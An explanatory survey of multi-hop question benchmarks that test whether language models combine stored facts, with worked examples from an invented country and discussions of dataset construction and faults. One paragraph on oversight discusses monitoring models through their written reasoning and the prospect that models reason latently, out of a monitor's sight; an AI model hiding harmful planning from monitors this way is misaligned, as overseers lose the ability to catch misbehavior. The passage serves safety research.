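# Multi-hop questions as tests of whether language models combine stored facts

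## Stored facts, hops and one-hop recall

A multi-hop question is meant to be answered by linking two or more facts. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a person has to know that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was Lula. Language models learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text. After this training, a model can produce many facts without finding them in its prompt, the text a user gives it. These are its stored facts. A one-hop question needs only one of them. Researchers use multi-hop questions to test whether a model can combine several.

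### Facts as triples

A fact is usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). Knowledge bases like Wikidata hold facts about millions of entities in this form. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) said that a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___" with the right word. They wrote a sentence pattern by hand for each relation and checked how high the model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates.

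A different pattern for the same relation could raise or lower the score, so Petroni and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the facts a model has stored. The same caution applies to any test of recall, because a model that misses "Florence" with one wording may still produce it with another. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that the fact is absent.

Two facts link up when the object of one is the subject of the other. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such a pair as (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), where e stands for an entity and r for a relation. They treat each relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another:

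r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so r2(r1(e1)) = e3.

In the song example, singer("Superstition") = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula, so mother(singer("Superstition")) = Lula. Each time a function is applied, that is one hop, a single fact lookup that goes from an entity and a relation to another entity or value. The chain starts at the head entity, e1 ("Superstition"), which the question names. It then passes through the bridge entity, e2 (Stevie Wonder), which the question only describes, as "the singer of 'Superstition'", and ends at the answer entity, e3 (Lula).

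A function returns one value, so the notation works only for relations with a single object, or with one object much better known than the rest. "Mother" meets this condition, but "child" doesn't when a parent has three children, because a question built on it would have several right answers.

### A small invented world

A model's training text may contain a real question along with its answer, so the facts below are fictional. They concern a country named Corvane and people and places connected with it.

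| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Lind | sister | Ilse Lind |
| Ilse Lind | place of birth | Dree |
| Treaty of Osk | leader of Corvane's delegation | Ilse Lind |
| Treaty of Osk | year of signing | 1911 |
| Dree | year it burned | 1906 |
| Corvane | chancellor, 1902 to 1908 | Anna Voss |
| Corvane | chancellor, 1908 to 1913 | Tomas Reyl |

Mara has only one sister, and Dree burned only once. The facts about the two chancellors fit the triple format badly because a chancellor holds office for a period and a triple has no slot for dates. The dates therefore have to be included in the relation.

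"Where was Ilse Lind born?" is a one-hop question. The two-hop question "Where was Mara Lind's sister born?" replaces Ilse's name with a description and has the same answer, Dree. A model that answers the first question correctly but misses the second has the birthplace but may lack the fact that Ilse is Mara's sister. Another one-hop question, "Who is Mara Lind's sister?", tests for that fact. The miss is a failure of composition only if the model answers this question correctly too, because it then has both facts but has not combined them.

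The table lists several types of multi-hop question under descriptive names. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use various labels for these types.

| Family | Question | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Where was Mara Lind's sister born? | Mara Lind → sister → Ilse Lind → place of birth → Dree |
| Event-participant | Where was the leader of Corvane's delegation at the Treaty of Osk born? | Treaty of Osk → leader of Corvane's delegation → Ilse Lind → place of birth → Dree |
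| Timeline | Who was chancellor of Corvane in the year of the Treaty of Osk? | Treaty of Osk → year of signing → 1911 → chancellor of Corvane in that year → Tomas Reyl |

The relationship question and the event-participant question start from different heads but end with the same stored fact, Ilse's birthplace. In the timeline question, the bridge is a year, 1911. The facts about the chancellors don't mention 1911, so the last hop requires a small comparison as well as a lookup: the model has to place 1911 between 1908 and 1913.

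Chains can be longer and can mix families. "Who was chancellor of Corvane when the birthplace of Mara Lind's sister burned?" takes four hops. Mara's sister is Ilse Lind, Ilse was born in Dree, Dree burned in 1906, and the chancellor of Corvane in 1906 was Anna Voss.

### One question, three tests

The meaning of a right answer to "Where was Mara Lind's sister born?" depends on what else is in the prompt and on what the model is allowed to write before it answers.

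One long-established kind of test gives the model documents containing the facts along with the question. A well-known example is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which has about 113,000 questions that paid workers wrote while looking at Wikipedia paragraphs. In one sample question, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the paper calls Thom Yorke the bridge entity. In one version of the test, the system gets ten paragraphs, the two it needs and eight distractors; in another, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Both versions test finding and reading, so a system can do well without any stored facts about Radiohead.

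HotpotQA is also a looser test of linking facts than it looks. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, a 2019 follow-up, reports that 27% of 100 hand-checked bridge questions from the ten-paragraph version needed more than one hop. Another 35% had distractors that were too weak, mostly because a reader could pick out the answer by its type alone.

Without documents, the model has to rely on stored facts. If it writes out its steps before answering, it is using written reasoning, also called chain of thought. Asked where Mara Lind's sister was born, the model might write that Mara's sister is Ilse Lind, that Ilse was born in Dree, and that the answer is therefore Dree. Once it has written the first step, Ilse's name is part of the text it is continuing, so the two-hop question has in effect become two one-hop questions. The model still has to break the question up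 correctly, but that is a different skill from combining the facts without writing out the steps.

Latent composition means combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) illustrate it in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with a fictional couple, Russ and Hay. They ask in which city Russ's spouse was born, once with an instruction to go step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. In the second version, Hay's name never appears, so if the model uses this bridge entity at all, it does so internally, before producing the first word of the answer.

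In a fourth arrangement, the facts are in the prompt but the model must still answer at once, which is easy to mistake for latent composition of stored facts. The results depend heavily on the model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them fill in Bob's year. Guessing among the three years gives 33%. No model of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) beat that reliably. The largest model of the standard design reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens, or word pieces, of unrelated text were added. These were base models, which had been through only the first round of training. Balesni and colleagues found that models with further training could combine two facts from the same prompt without writing any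 steps. Neither result shows how well a model combines facts that it has to recall.

### Early results on composition

By the end of 2019 there was good evidence that language models could recall single facts, but they seemed much worse at combining them. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to predict missing words, on eight reasoning tasks. One task, called encyclopedic composition, included questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" Others asked about the spouse of an actor in a given film, or the headquarters of a company that a given person had founded. Each question had three possible answers, and the wrong ones were similar to the right one, such as a nearby year or another city in the same country.

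Talmor and colleagues first trained each model on the single facts that the questions required, so that wrong answers would be unlikely to come from not knowing those facts, and then on examples of composed questions. Guessing would score 33%. The best language model scored 53%, and a simpler system with no language-model training scored 54%. Two of the researchers took the tests and averaged 85%. What BERT and RoBERTa had learned from general text was evidently of little use for this task. The researchers add that a failure might come from the phrasing of the questions and need not mean that the model lacks the skill. The models are seven years old and tiny by present standards, so the result is now of historical interest.

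In 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, then OpenAI's main models, on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed to answer combined questions even when they could answer the single-fact questions behind them, a problem Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes and extends that work, and finds the gap again in newer models. The important step was to count failures only among questions whose single facts the model gets right. *oLMpics* had tried to ensure that models knew the facts by teaching them. Press and colleagues instead checked for the facts behind each question, so their method works even for models whose training outside researchers don't control.

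### Why researchers care

One practical reason is that people often ask about things by description, and a stored fact is of limited use if the model can produce it only in reply to the right name. *Composition Collapse* (2026) states in its subtitle that stable factual knowledge does not imply compositional reasoning. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme case by training a small model from scratch on an artificial world. The model learned the single facts but succeeded on new two-hop questions only when the second fact had already served as a second hop during training.

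A model that combines facts also has less to memorize, because it needs only the single facts. In that artificial world, each entity is the subject of 20 facts, so as many as 20 × 20 = 400 two-hop chains can start from one entity. A model that does not combine facts would have to memorize the end of every chain separately.

Memorized combinations also become outdated when one of the underlying facts changes. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, give the example of the British prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. After someone updates that fact in a model, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too, although nobody edited it directly. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for such consequences. In the invented world, correcting Ilse's birthplace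 should also update the answers to the questions about Mara's sister and the treaty.

Models that can recall a fact often fail to combine it with another. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught new facts to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of two-hop questions correctly when the new fact supplied the bridge. Before the update, the same models answered only 51 to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly from their original knowledge, so the update considerably worsened an existing weakness. Shi's modified training method raised accuracy on the questions using new facts to between 62 and 71%, which suggests that much of the trouble lay in how ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact.

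The last reason concerns oversight. Developers monitor advanced models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works only as long as the models need to write it. Balesni and colleagues reason that if a model cannot combine even two facts without writing, it would probably also have to write out the far longer reasoning behind a seriously harmful plan. More recent reports weaken that reassurance. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of a set of two-hop questions without written reasoning, against 9.7% for the older GPT-4. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks its GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded".

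Combining two facts about a prize-winner is much simpler than forming a concealed plan, and a score on two-hop questions does not measure the gap between them. Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers test directly whether monitoring works, by giving models realistic tasks and seeing whether a monitor that reads their reasoning catches misbehavior.

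## Relationship questions: from one entity to another

Relationship questions follow links such as "sister", "founder" or "place of birth" from one entity to the next. A program can easily assemble them in bulk from the triples in a knowledge base. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) made 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata this way for *Hopping Too Late*. But if one of the facts has two right answers, or the wording is clumsy, a model can get the question wrong for reasons unrelated to combining facts.

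### Building a question step by step

To write the question "Where was Mara Lind's sister born?" from the invented world, the writer first chooses relations that each lead to one answer. Everyone has one place of birth, and Mara has only one sister.

The writer then looks for two linked facts, such as (Mara Lind, sister, Ilse Lind) and (Ilse Lind, place of birth, Dree), which share Ilse. Biran and colleagues started with the shared entity, or bridge. They picked entities with many Wikidata entries, then looked for a fact leading to each one and a fact leading from it. Wikidata gives every entity its own identifier, so the match is exact. Joining ready-made questions in ordinary language is harder, because one name can refer to two different things. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, built questions of two to four hops from single questions about Wikipedia text.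 They joined two questions only if software labeled both names as the same type of entity, a Wikipedia search gave the same first result for both, and a model that links names to Wikipedia pages linked both to the same page. The people who later wrote out the combined questions rejected only 8% of the pairs.

Next, the writer hides the bridge by replacing Ilse's name with "Mara Lind's sister", a description taken from the first fact. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for this step. One chain linked a man named Louis Joseph to his country of citizenship, France, and France to its continent, Europe. GPT-4o was asked to write a question about the continent without mentioning France.

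A model may recall a fact with one phrasing and miss it with another, so the next step is to write several versions. For *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) wrote four patterns for each relation. This gave each pair of relations 16 possible wordings, and they picked one at random for each question. Their patterns are unfinished statements, such as "Mara Lind's sister was born in the town of", because even a model with only the first round of training can continue a sentence. Filling in patterns by program can produce odd results. *Memory Injections* (2023) gives the example "The country of citizenship of the director of Lilli's Marriage is", where the expected ending is "Dutch" rather than the name of a country. The researchers found many such flaws and wrote another 106 pairs of one-hop and multi-hop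 prompts by hand.

The question should also have only one correct answer. "Where was Mara Lind's sister born?" has several even if Mara has only one sister, because the town, province and country would all be true answers. Asking "In which town was Mara Lind's sister born?" solves this. Qian and colleagues used a language model to reject questions without a unique answer, such as "Name a country associated with this person".

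The other check is whether the question splits back into the intended facts. Someone who has not seen the chain should break the question about Mara into "Who is Mara Lind's sister?" and "Where was Ilse Lind born?" Qian and colleagues used a separate model for this check too, and discarded a question if the split skipped a step or brought in an unrelated entity. Trivedi and colleagues tested whether the second question depends on the first. They deleted the bridge from the second question and dropped the pair if a trained model could still find the answer. In this example, the shortened question would be something like "In which town was she born?"

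### Choosing relations and names

Relations such as "child" can have several right answers. Yang and colleagues left them out. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, kept some of them but removed the cases where they found more than one answer. One remaining question is "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?", about a 17th-century king of Gorkha. The question is fair only if he had just one grandchild. A knowledge base can't guarantee that, because it may list only one of a parent's four children.

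A program can look up a triple by either of its entities, but a language model that has learned "Ilse Lind was born in Dree" may be unable to produce Ilse's name when asked who was born in Dree. To find out whether a model has the facts for a chain, researchers therefore have to test each fact in the direction the chain uses it. Yang and colleagues did this for the first hop by using the same phrase, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", in both the one-hop and the two-hop question.

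Some words, such as "grandfather", express two hops at once. Ho and colleagues used 28 logical rules to create questions with such words. Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln and her father was James Hanks, so one question is "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" By contrast, "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" mentions both steps. *ConRAG* (2026) points out that a word like "grandfather" gives no hint of the bridge. This should make the question harder. But biographies often name a person's grandparents directly, so a model may have stored the answer as a single fact. A right answer about Lincoln's grandfather is therefore weaker evidence of composition than one about the film company's founder.

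Words that combine more than one relation, such as "grandmother", can also be ambiguous. Most people have two grandmothers, and Hindi has separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) covers 25 family relations for which Hindi, Tamil or Korean makes such distinctions, while English often has only a broad word such as "uncle" or "aunt". Translating a question can therefore change how many right answers it has.

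Many entities have several names, so Yang and colleagues gave each entity a list of alternative names from Wikidata, which lets "US" count as "United States". But a long list can also give a model credit for repeating a name from the question. One question by Ho and colleagues asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and the father is John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, so a model could repeat "John Cecil" and be marked correct if the list included that name. Yang and colleagues removed cases where the names of the head, bridge and answer contained one another.

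They also avoided facts that change, such as a company's chief executive or a person's spouse, because models trained at different times would have learned different answers. Biran and colleagues did use spouses, and their main example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with the answer Yoko Ono. John Lennon was married to Cynthia Powell before Ono, so the question works only because his marriage to Ono is much better known.

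### Chains and five other structures

A question can depend on several facts without being a chain. Qian and colleagues sorted multi-hop questions into six structures borrowed from logic. Their benchmark tests unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen facts from a trained model, by checking whether indirect questions can still bring out a removed fact. They made 500 questions for each structure from the facts in MQuAKE, and a smaller set from the Harry Potter books.

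The table gives an example of each structure. It adds two facts to the invented world: everyone born in Dree is a citizen of Corvane, and Ilse Lind published poems as I. Marsh.

| Structure | Example | Answer | Stored facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | In which town was Mara Lind's sister born? | Dree | Two: Mara's sister and Ilse's birthplace |
| Rule applied to a case | Of which country is Ilse Lind a citizen? | Corvane | Two: Ilse's birthplace and the rule about Dree |
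| Alias substitution | In which town was the poet I. Marsh born? | Dree | Two: who Marsh was and Ilse's birthplace |
| Intersection | Which office did both Anna Voss and Tomas Reyl hold? | Chancellor of Corvane | Two, though either one gives the answer away |
| Elimination | If the chancellor of Corvane was not Anna Voss, who was it? | Tomas Reyl | One: Reyl was chancellor |
| Backward inference | Everyone born in Dree is a citizen of Corvane. Jon Hale is not a citizen. What follows about his birthplace? | It was not Dree | None |

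Chain, rule and alias questions can each require two linked facts, but whether they do depends on the wording and on the model's training data. One Harry Potter question of the rule type, "What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker?", includes the fact that Harry is a Seeker, so the model only has to recall that Seekers catch the Snitch. An alias question requires two facts only if the model doesn't already connect the answer with both names. Most biographies of Samuel Clemens also call him Mark Twain, so a model can learn Mark Twain's birthplace directly.

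An intersection question can involve two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so there is no bridge entity. Such a question can also have more than one correct answer. The intended answer to "What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common?" is that both are owls, but both also deliver letters.

A model can answer an elimination question from a single fact, as in the table, unless it has to work out which candidate to exclude. The backward-inference example from the Harry Potter set requires even less recall. The model is given a rule about Dumbledore's students, told that "Entity X" does not fit it, and asked what follows. No model has stored facts about Entity X, so this tests logic applied to the prompt.

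Splitting the question back into its facts does not catch these cases, because a question that states its premises also splits into them. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) describes a stricter audit that counts a hop only if the wording forces someone answering the question to make it. By that standard, only the chain, the rule and the alias among the table's six examples are two-hop questions about stored facts.

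Other benchmarks combine chains. One three-hop question from Trivedi and colleagues requires finding what McDonaldization is named after (McDonald's) and, separately, which country Horndean is in (England). The last hop uses both answers to find the year the first McDonald's opened in England (1974). Ho and colleagues also joined chains by comparison, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" Working out the answer requires identifying both directors and their birth dates, but a guess is right half the time. Yang and colleagues left out comparisons because guessing is hard to rule out with only two possible answers.

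### Invented populations

Researchers rarely know everything a model has read about real people. *Training a Knowledge Base* (Pan and Yu, 2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions in the style of HotpotQA almost perfectly without any documents. One solution is to generate a population of fictional people.

Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues wrote a program that does this on demand (*PhantomWiki*, 2025). It builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child, then makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. Each person gets a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies. The program turns these facts into short articles using fixed sentence patterns. The researchers had tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

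A small grammar produces the questions. It lets the program refer to a person by name or as "the [relation] of" another person, whom it can describe in the same way. Repeating this produces longer questions, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" A question can also start from a description, such as "the person whose hobby is birdwatching", or ask for an attribute or a number. The program stores the whole population as facts and rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, which returns every correct answer. The questions can therefore include relations like "friend", even though they have many answers. The model has to list all the right names, and its score falls if it misses some or adds wrong ones.

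Pan and Yu generated a similar population of 500 people and divided the questions into ten categories:

- chains of one, two and three hops from a named person (three categories);
- counts (two categories);
- questions that the model should decline to answer;
- questions that identify someone by several conditions and no name;
- overlaps between sets;
- superlatives, based on dates of birth;
- reverse lookups, which start from the value of a fact and have exactly one answer.

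In both projects, the models read or search the invented documents while answering, so the scores don't measure recall of stored facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. They arranged up to 500 people in five layers and linked everyone below the top to people in the next layer up. Each relation, such as "instructor" or "teacher", led from one person to exactly one other. A question that started in the bottom layer could take up to four hops and always had one answer.

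### Why hop count does not settle difficulty

The number of hops in a question depends partly on how the facts are divided. Trivedi and colleagues count three in "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" because Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Someone who already knows that people in Belfast use the pound needs only two. Gong and colleagues split single relations in a question into several steps, counting "nephew" as two and "second cousin" as five.

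Longer chains give a model more chances to fail. If it gets each hop right with probability p, and the hops are independent, it gets a k-hop question right with probability p^k. At p = 0.9, that is 81% for two hops and about 66% for four. Trivedi and colleagues use this formula but point out that it doesn't hold if a model can guess the last hop without the earlier ones, because its chance of success then does not fall as the chain grows.

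In tests with documents, models generally score lower on questions with more hops, but there are exceptions. Gong and colleagues found this decline for every model and prompting method they tested. *GRADE* (2025) reports a similar decline from two to five hops, but its researchers needed a second scale for how hard the relevant documents were to find. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text and images, models did worse on three-hop questions than on four-hop ones, probably because the hardest type of image question takes three hops.

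For stored facts, the type of bridge can matter far more than the number of hops. All 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues' set, have two hops. In some, the bridge is a country, as when a question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. In others, it is a year, as when a question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o got 84.5% of the country questions and 5.7% of the year questions right, counting only questions whose two facts it knew. Even before that restriction there were only 166 country questions, so the first figure is imprecise, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often in training.

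This makes a benchmark's average score hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 7.6% overall on SOCRATES, but 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, largely because the researchers removed questions whose head and answer appeared together in a document. The same model would have scored much higher if more of the questions had a country as the bridge.

The variety of possible chains also matters. The larger population used by Yao and colleagues has 20 relations, so there are 20² = 400 possible combinations for a two-hop question about one person and 20⁴ = 160,000 for a four-hop question. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions after training on 20,000 examples, but they needed ten times as many for three hops and a hundred times as many for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of the four-hop questions, leaving 20 × 20 = 400 combinations,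 20,000 examples were enough again. They conclude that long chains require so many examples more because of the number of combinations than the number of facts to be joined. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two factors, since a model could learn the two fixed hops as a single lookup, which would make the chain shorter as well as less varied.

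## Event-participant questions: from an event to the people in it

A triple links two things, which works well for facts such as someone's sister or birthplace. An event usually involves more than two. For example, a treaty has negotiators from several countries, a place and a date. Event-participant questions start from an event, or from someone who took part in it, and the answer depends on who had which role.

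### Events as nodes

*ESTER* (2021), a set of reading questions about events, defines an event as a trigger word together with its subject, object, time and location. The trigger is the verb or noun that most clearly expresses what happened. In "Ilse Lind signed a treaty with Piet Oren in Osk in 1911", the trigger is "signed", and a single triple cannot record the signers, treaty, place and year together. *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (Noy and Rector, 2006) describes the same limit in the standard languages for putting data on the web, where a property can link only two individuals, or an individual and a value.

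Splitting the event into several triples can lose information. Suppose that Ilse signed one treaty with Piet Oren in 1911 and another with Clara Venn in 1920. Four triples could record that she signed a treaty with Oren, signed one with Venn, signed one in 1911 and signed one in 1920, but they wouldn't show which treaty came first. Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026), in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, give the example of a trade deal between China, Japan and South Korea, which looks exactly like three separate deals when it is split into pairs of countries.

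The usual solution is to make the event its own entity, or node, with separate links to each participant, the place and the date. The name of each link gives the role. The Treaty of Osk is already such a node in the invented world. The table repeats the treaty's facts and adds a second delegation, from a country named Halmark, and three more events.

| Event | Role or property | Value |
|---|---|---|
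| Treaty of Osk | leader of Corvane's delegation | Ilse Lind |
| Treaty of Osk | leader of Halmark's delegation | Piet Oren |
| Treaty of Osk | place of signing | Osk |
| Treaty of Osk | year of signing | 1911 |
| Harbor Conference | chair | Ilse Lind |
| Fire of Dree | year | 1906 |
| Fire of Dree | led to | Dree Inquiry |
| Dree Inquiry | chair | Petra Sohn |

The extra nodes make a database larger, which Ahrabian and colleagues consider too inefficient for forecasting political events. They propose a format in which one fact can hold whole groups of participants. About a quarter of the facts in their collection, which covers 2018 to 2024, need it. The extra node helps question writers, however, because it can serve as a bridge. They also have plenty of events to draw on. *Event-QA* (Souza Costa, Gottschalk and Demidova, 2020) contains 1,000 queries for a database of more than 970,000 events.

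### Four shapes of question

| Shape | Question | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Event to participant to attribute | In which town was the leader of Corvane's delegation at the Treaty of Osk born? | Treaty of Osk → leader of Corvane's delegation → Ilse Lind → place of birth → Dree |
| Participant to event to participant | Who led the delegation that negotiated a treaty with Ilse Lind's? | Ilse Lind → treaty she negotiated → Treaty of Osk → leader of the other delegation → Piet Oren |
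| Event to shared participant to event | Which conference did the leader of Corvane's delegation at the Treaty of Osk chair? | Treaty of Osk → leader of Corvane's delegation → Ilse Lind → conference she chaired → Harbor Conference |
| Cause to effect to participant | Who chaired the inquiry that the Fire of Dree led to? | Fire of Dree → led to → Dree Inquiry → chair → Petra Sohn |

A chain can also leave an event through its date, which makes it a timeline question.

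To write the second question, the writer picks an event with two known participants, names one and asks for the other. The treaty is the bridge, so the question must not name it. The question should not name Halmark either, because if Corvane and Halmark signed only one treaty, "Who led Halmark's delegation at the talks with Ilse Lind's?" can be answered without knowing anything about Ilse.

The one-hop checks have to test each fact in the same direction as the chain uses it. The check for the first fact is "At which treaty talks did Ilse Lind lead a delegation?", and the check for the second is "Who led the delegation opposite Ilse Lind's at the Treaty of Osk?"

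Even when well worded, questions of this shape give fairly weak evidence of composition. A sentence such as "Ilse Lind and Piet Oren signed the Treaty of Osk" names both the head and the answer, so a model could learn to connect the two names without using the treaty. The question about the leader's birthplace is a better test, because a history of the treaty is less likely to mention where she was born.

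Longer questions combine these shapes. *MEQA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) joins events from datasets that already labelled the participants, producing 2,243 questions. One chain starts with the news outlet Al-Monitor, then moves to an event it reported, to all the events that happened before that one, and finally to their victims.

### Three common faults

The most obvious fault is that several people can have the same role. "Who signed the Treaty of Osk?" has at least two right answers if both leaders signed. The writer can ask about a narrower role, such as the leader of Corvane's delegation, or accept a list of answers. Li and colleagues count every victim as an answer in the Al-Monitor example.

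A description can also fit more than one event. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who finished eighth in "a specific tournament held in Birmingham, England". The tournament may have taken place in several years or had several divisions. Naming the year doesn't always help. *IRB* also rejects a question about "the film" that premiered at Cannes in 2023, since the festival premieres many films every year.

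The third fault is that the event's name may reveal the answer. If historians called the Treaty of Osk the Lind–Oren Treaty, a model could name the negotiators without having stored anything about them. Disaster names often cause this problem because they include a place. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, therefore told the model that wrote their questions not to ask which country a disaster had affected. For multi-hop training questions, they allowed it to mention only the disaster's type, month and year.

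Leaving out the name can bring back the second fault. "The earthquake of May 2034" doesn't reveal the location, but it identifies the event only if there was just one earthquake that month.

### Repairing a vague question

Do and colleagues deal with vague descriptions by adding one fact at a time. Their program, IRB, takes sentences with citations from recent Wikipedia articles and uses a language model to check that the cited pages support them. The model then turns each sentence into triples. The program hides one entity, which becomes the answer. The model writes a question from the first triple and revises it as each of the others is added.

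One of their examples begins with "What event occurred on 2 January 2023?" This has countless right answers. The revisions go as follows:

1. The model adds the time, 13:59 in eastern Australia, which rules out most other events that day.
2. It adds that the event happened "near a specific location". This rules out nothing, but gives the next detail something to attach to.
3. It adds that the location is in Gold Coast, a city.
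4. It adds that Gold Coast is in Queensland.

Each question asks for an event at a particular minute in a particular city. A language model then judges whether the question has only one answer, and another prompt tidies the wording. Pairs of students checked 200 finished questions and found that 94.5% were clear and had a single correct answer. Of the other 11, ten were badly formed and one had several possible answers.

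These revisions make the question more precise without necessarily adding hops. Nobody has to identify the location in Gold Coast to answer the question, so the unnamed location isn't a real bridge. To make two-hop questions, Do and colleagues join two sets of triples when the answer to one question is an entity named in the other question, then replace that name with a description.

Only 62 of the 1,000 questions in their benchmark are of this kind. Without documents, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of the one-hop questions and 29% of the two-hop questions right, while the smaller GPT-5 mini got 12.9% and 14.5%. The sample is small, and the researchers did not check whether the models knew both facts behind each question, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the models can combine facts.

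### Fictional news with the documents supplied

Inventing the events lets a question writer control how many of them fit a description. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, had GPT-4o write 15 fictional timelines of ten news events each, with 20 to 30 numbered sentences per event. The model also kept a record of every fictional person, company and place. To stop the stories from following real news, the researchers had the model propose several incompatible next events and picked one at random.

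For each multi-hop question, GPT-4o chose two sentences, often from different events, that involved the same named entity. In one timeline, a food blogger named Selvia Renek publishes a piece about a company's suppliers, and it spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. Later she questions whether a new certification program will be robust enough. The question asks what "the author of an investigative piece associated with the hashtag #SourcingScandal" questioned about the program. Renek is the bridge because she takes part in both events. The researchers then had GPT-4o answer the questions using only the chosen sentences. They discarded the 42.5% of questions it got wrong, including some about lengths of time.

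NeoQA gives models the news articles along with the question, so it does not test stored facts. It does show how easily a multi-hop question can be answerable without its bridge. Seven small open models chose the right answer to 68 to 83% of multi-hop questions when they had all the articles. Glockner and colleagues then removed the articles that identified the bridge, which made "unanswerable" the correct choice. When the models got this wrong, they chose the original answer in 70 to 91% of cases. In the Renek example, a model may be able to find the right sentence from the mention of the certification program, without knowing who wrote the earlier piece.

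Using invented events doesn't rule out guessing either. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the questions, a sample of them with four answer options and no articles. It got 53.6% of the multi-hop questions right, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers found no obvious clues in the wording. They suspect that text written by one language model is easier for a similar model to predict.

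### ParallelEvents: fictional events as stored facts

Zheng and colleagues also invented events, but they trained models on them, so their benchmark, ParallelEvents, does test stored facts. It has 41 graphs of fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, with 24,530 entities in total. The events include natural disasters, a British general election, an economic crisis, the founding of new cities, and sports competitions such as the 2034 World Cup. The researchers chose future events partly because changes to real facts can conflict with the rest of a model's knowledge.

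Each event is a node with three types of link. An attribute link leads to a value, as in (Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots). A relational link leads to another entity, such as Japan, where the typhoon struck. A causal link leads to another event, such as the floods the typhoon caused in Okinawa.

The researchers created each event by giving a language model a real Wikidata entry and asking for a fictional one in the same format. For a pair of linked disasters, the second entry had to list the first as its cause. Two people then checked that details were consistent, such as a typhoon's severity matching its wind speed, that tournament brackets were valid, and that no two disasters happened in the same place at the same time. The team discarded and regenerated 27% of the events because they were incoherent, unrealistic or too similar to others, and edited 35% of the entities in those they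 kept. Common errors included duplicate coaches and dates in the wrong order. Construction took about 350 hours.

The benchmark has three types of question:

- **One-hop questions** ask for a single new fact, such as a typhoon's wind speed.
- **Multi-hop questions** follow a chain of 3.06 links on average. About 27% have two hops, 40% have three and 26% have four. Some chains include a causal link.
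- **Causal questions** ask about consequences that are not in the graph, such as effects on the economy or on people's behavior. An answer counts as correct if it identifies a relevant event and the right trend.

People checked and rewrote all the test questions. Two language models marked the answers, and a person settled the 5.7% on which they disagreed.

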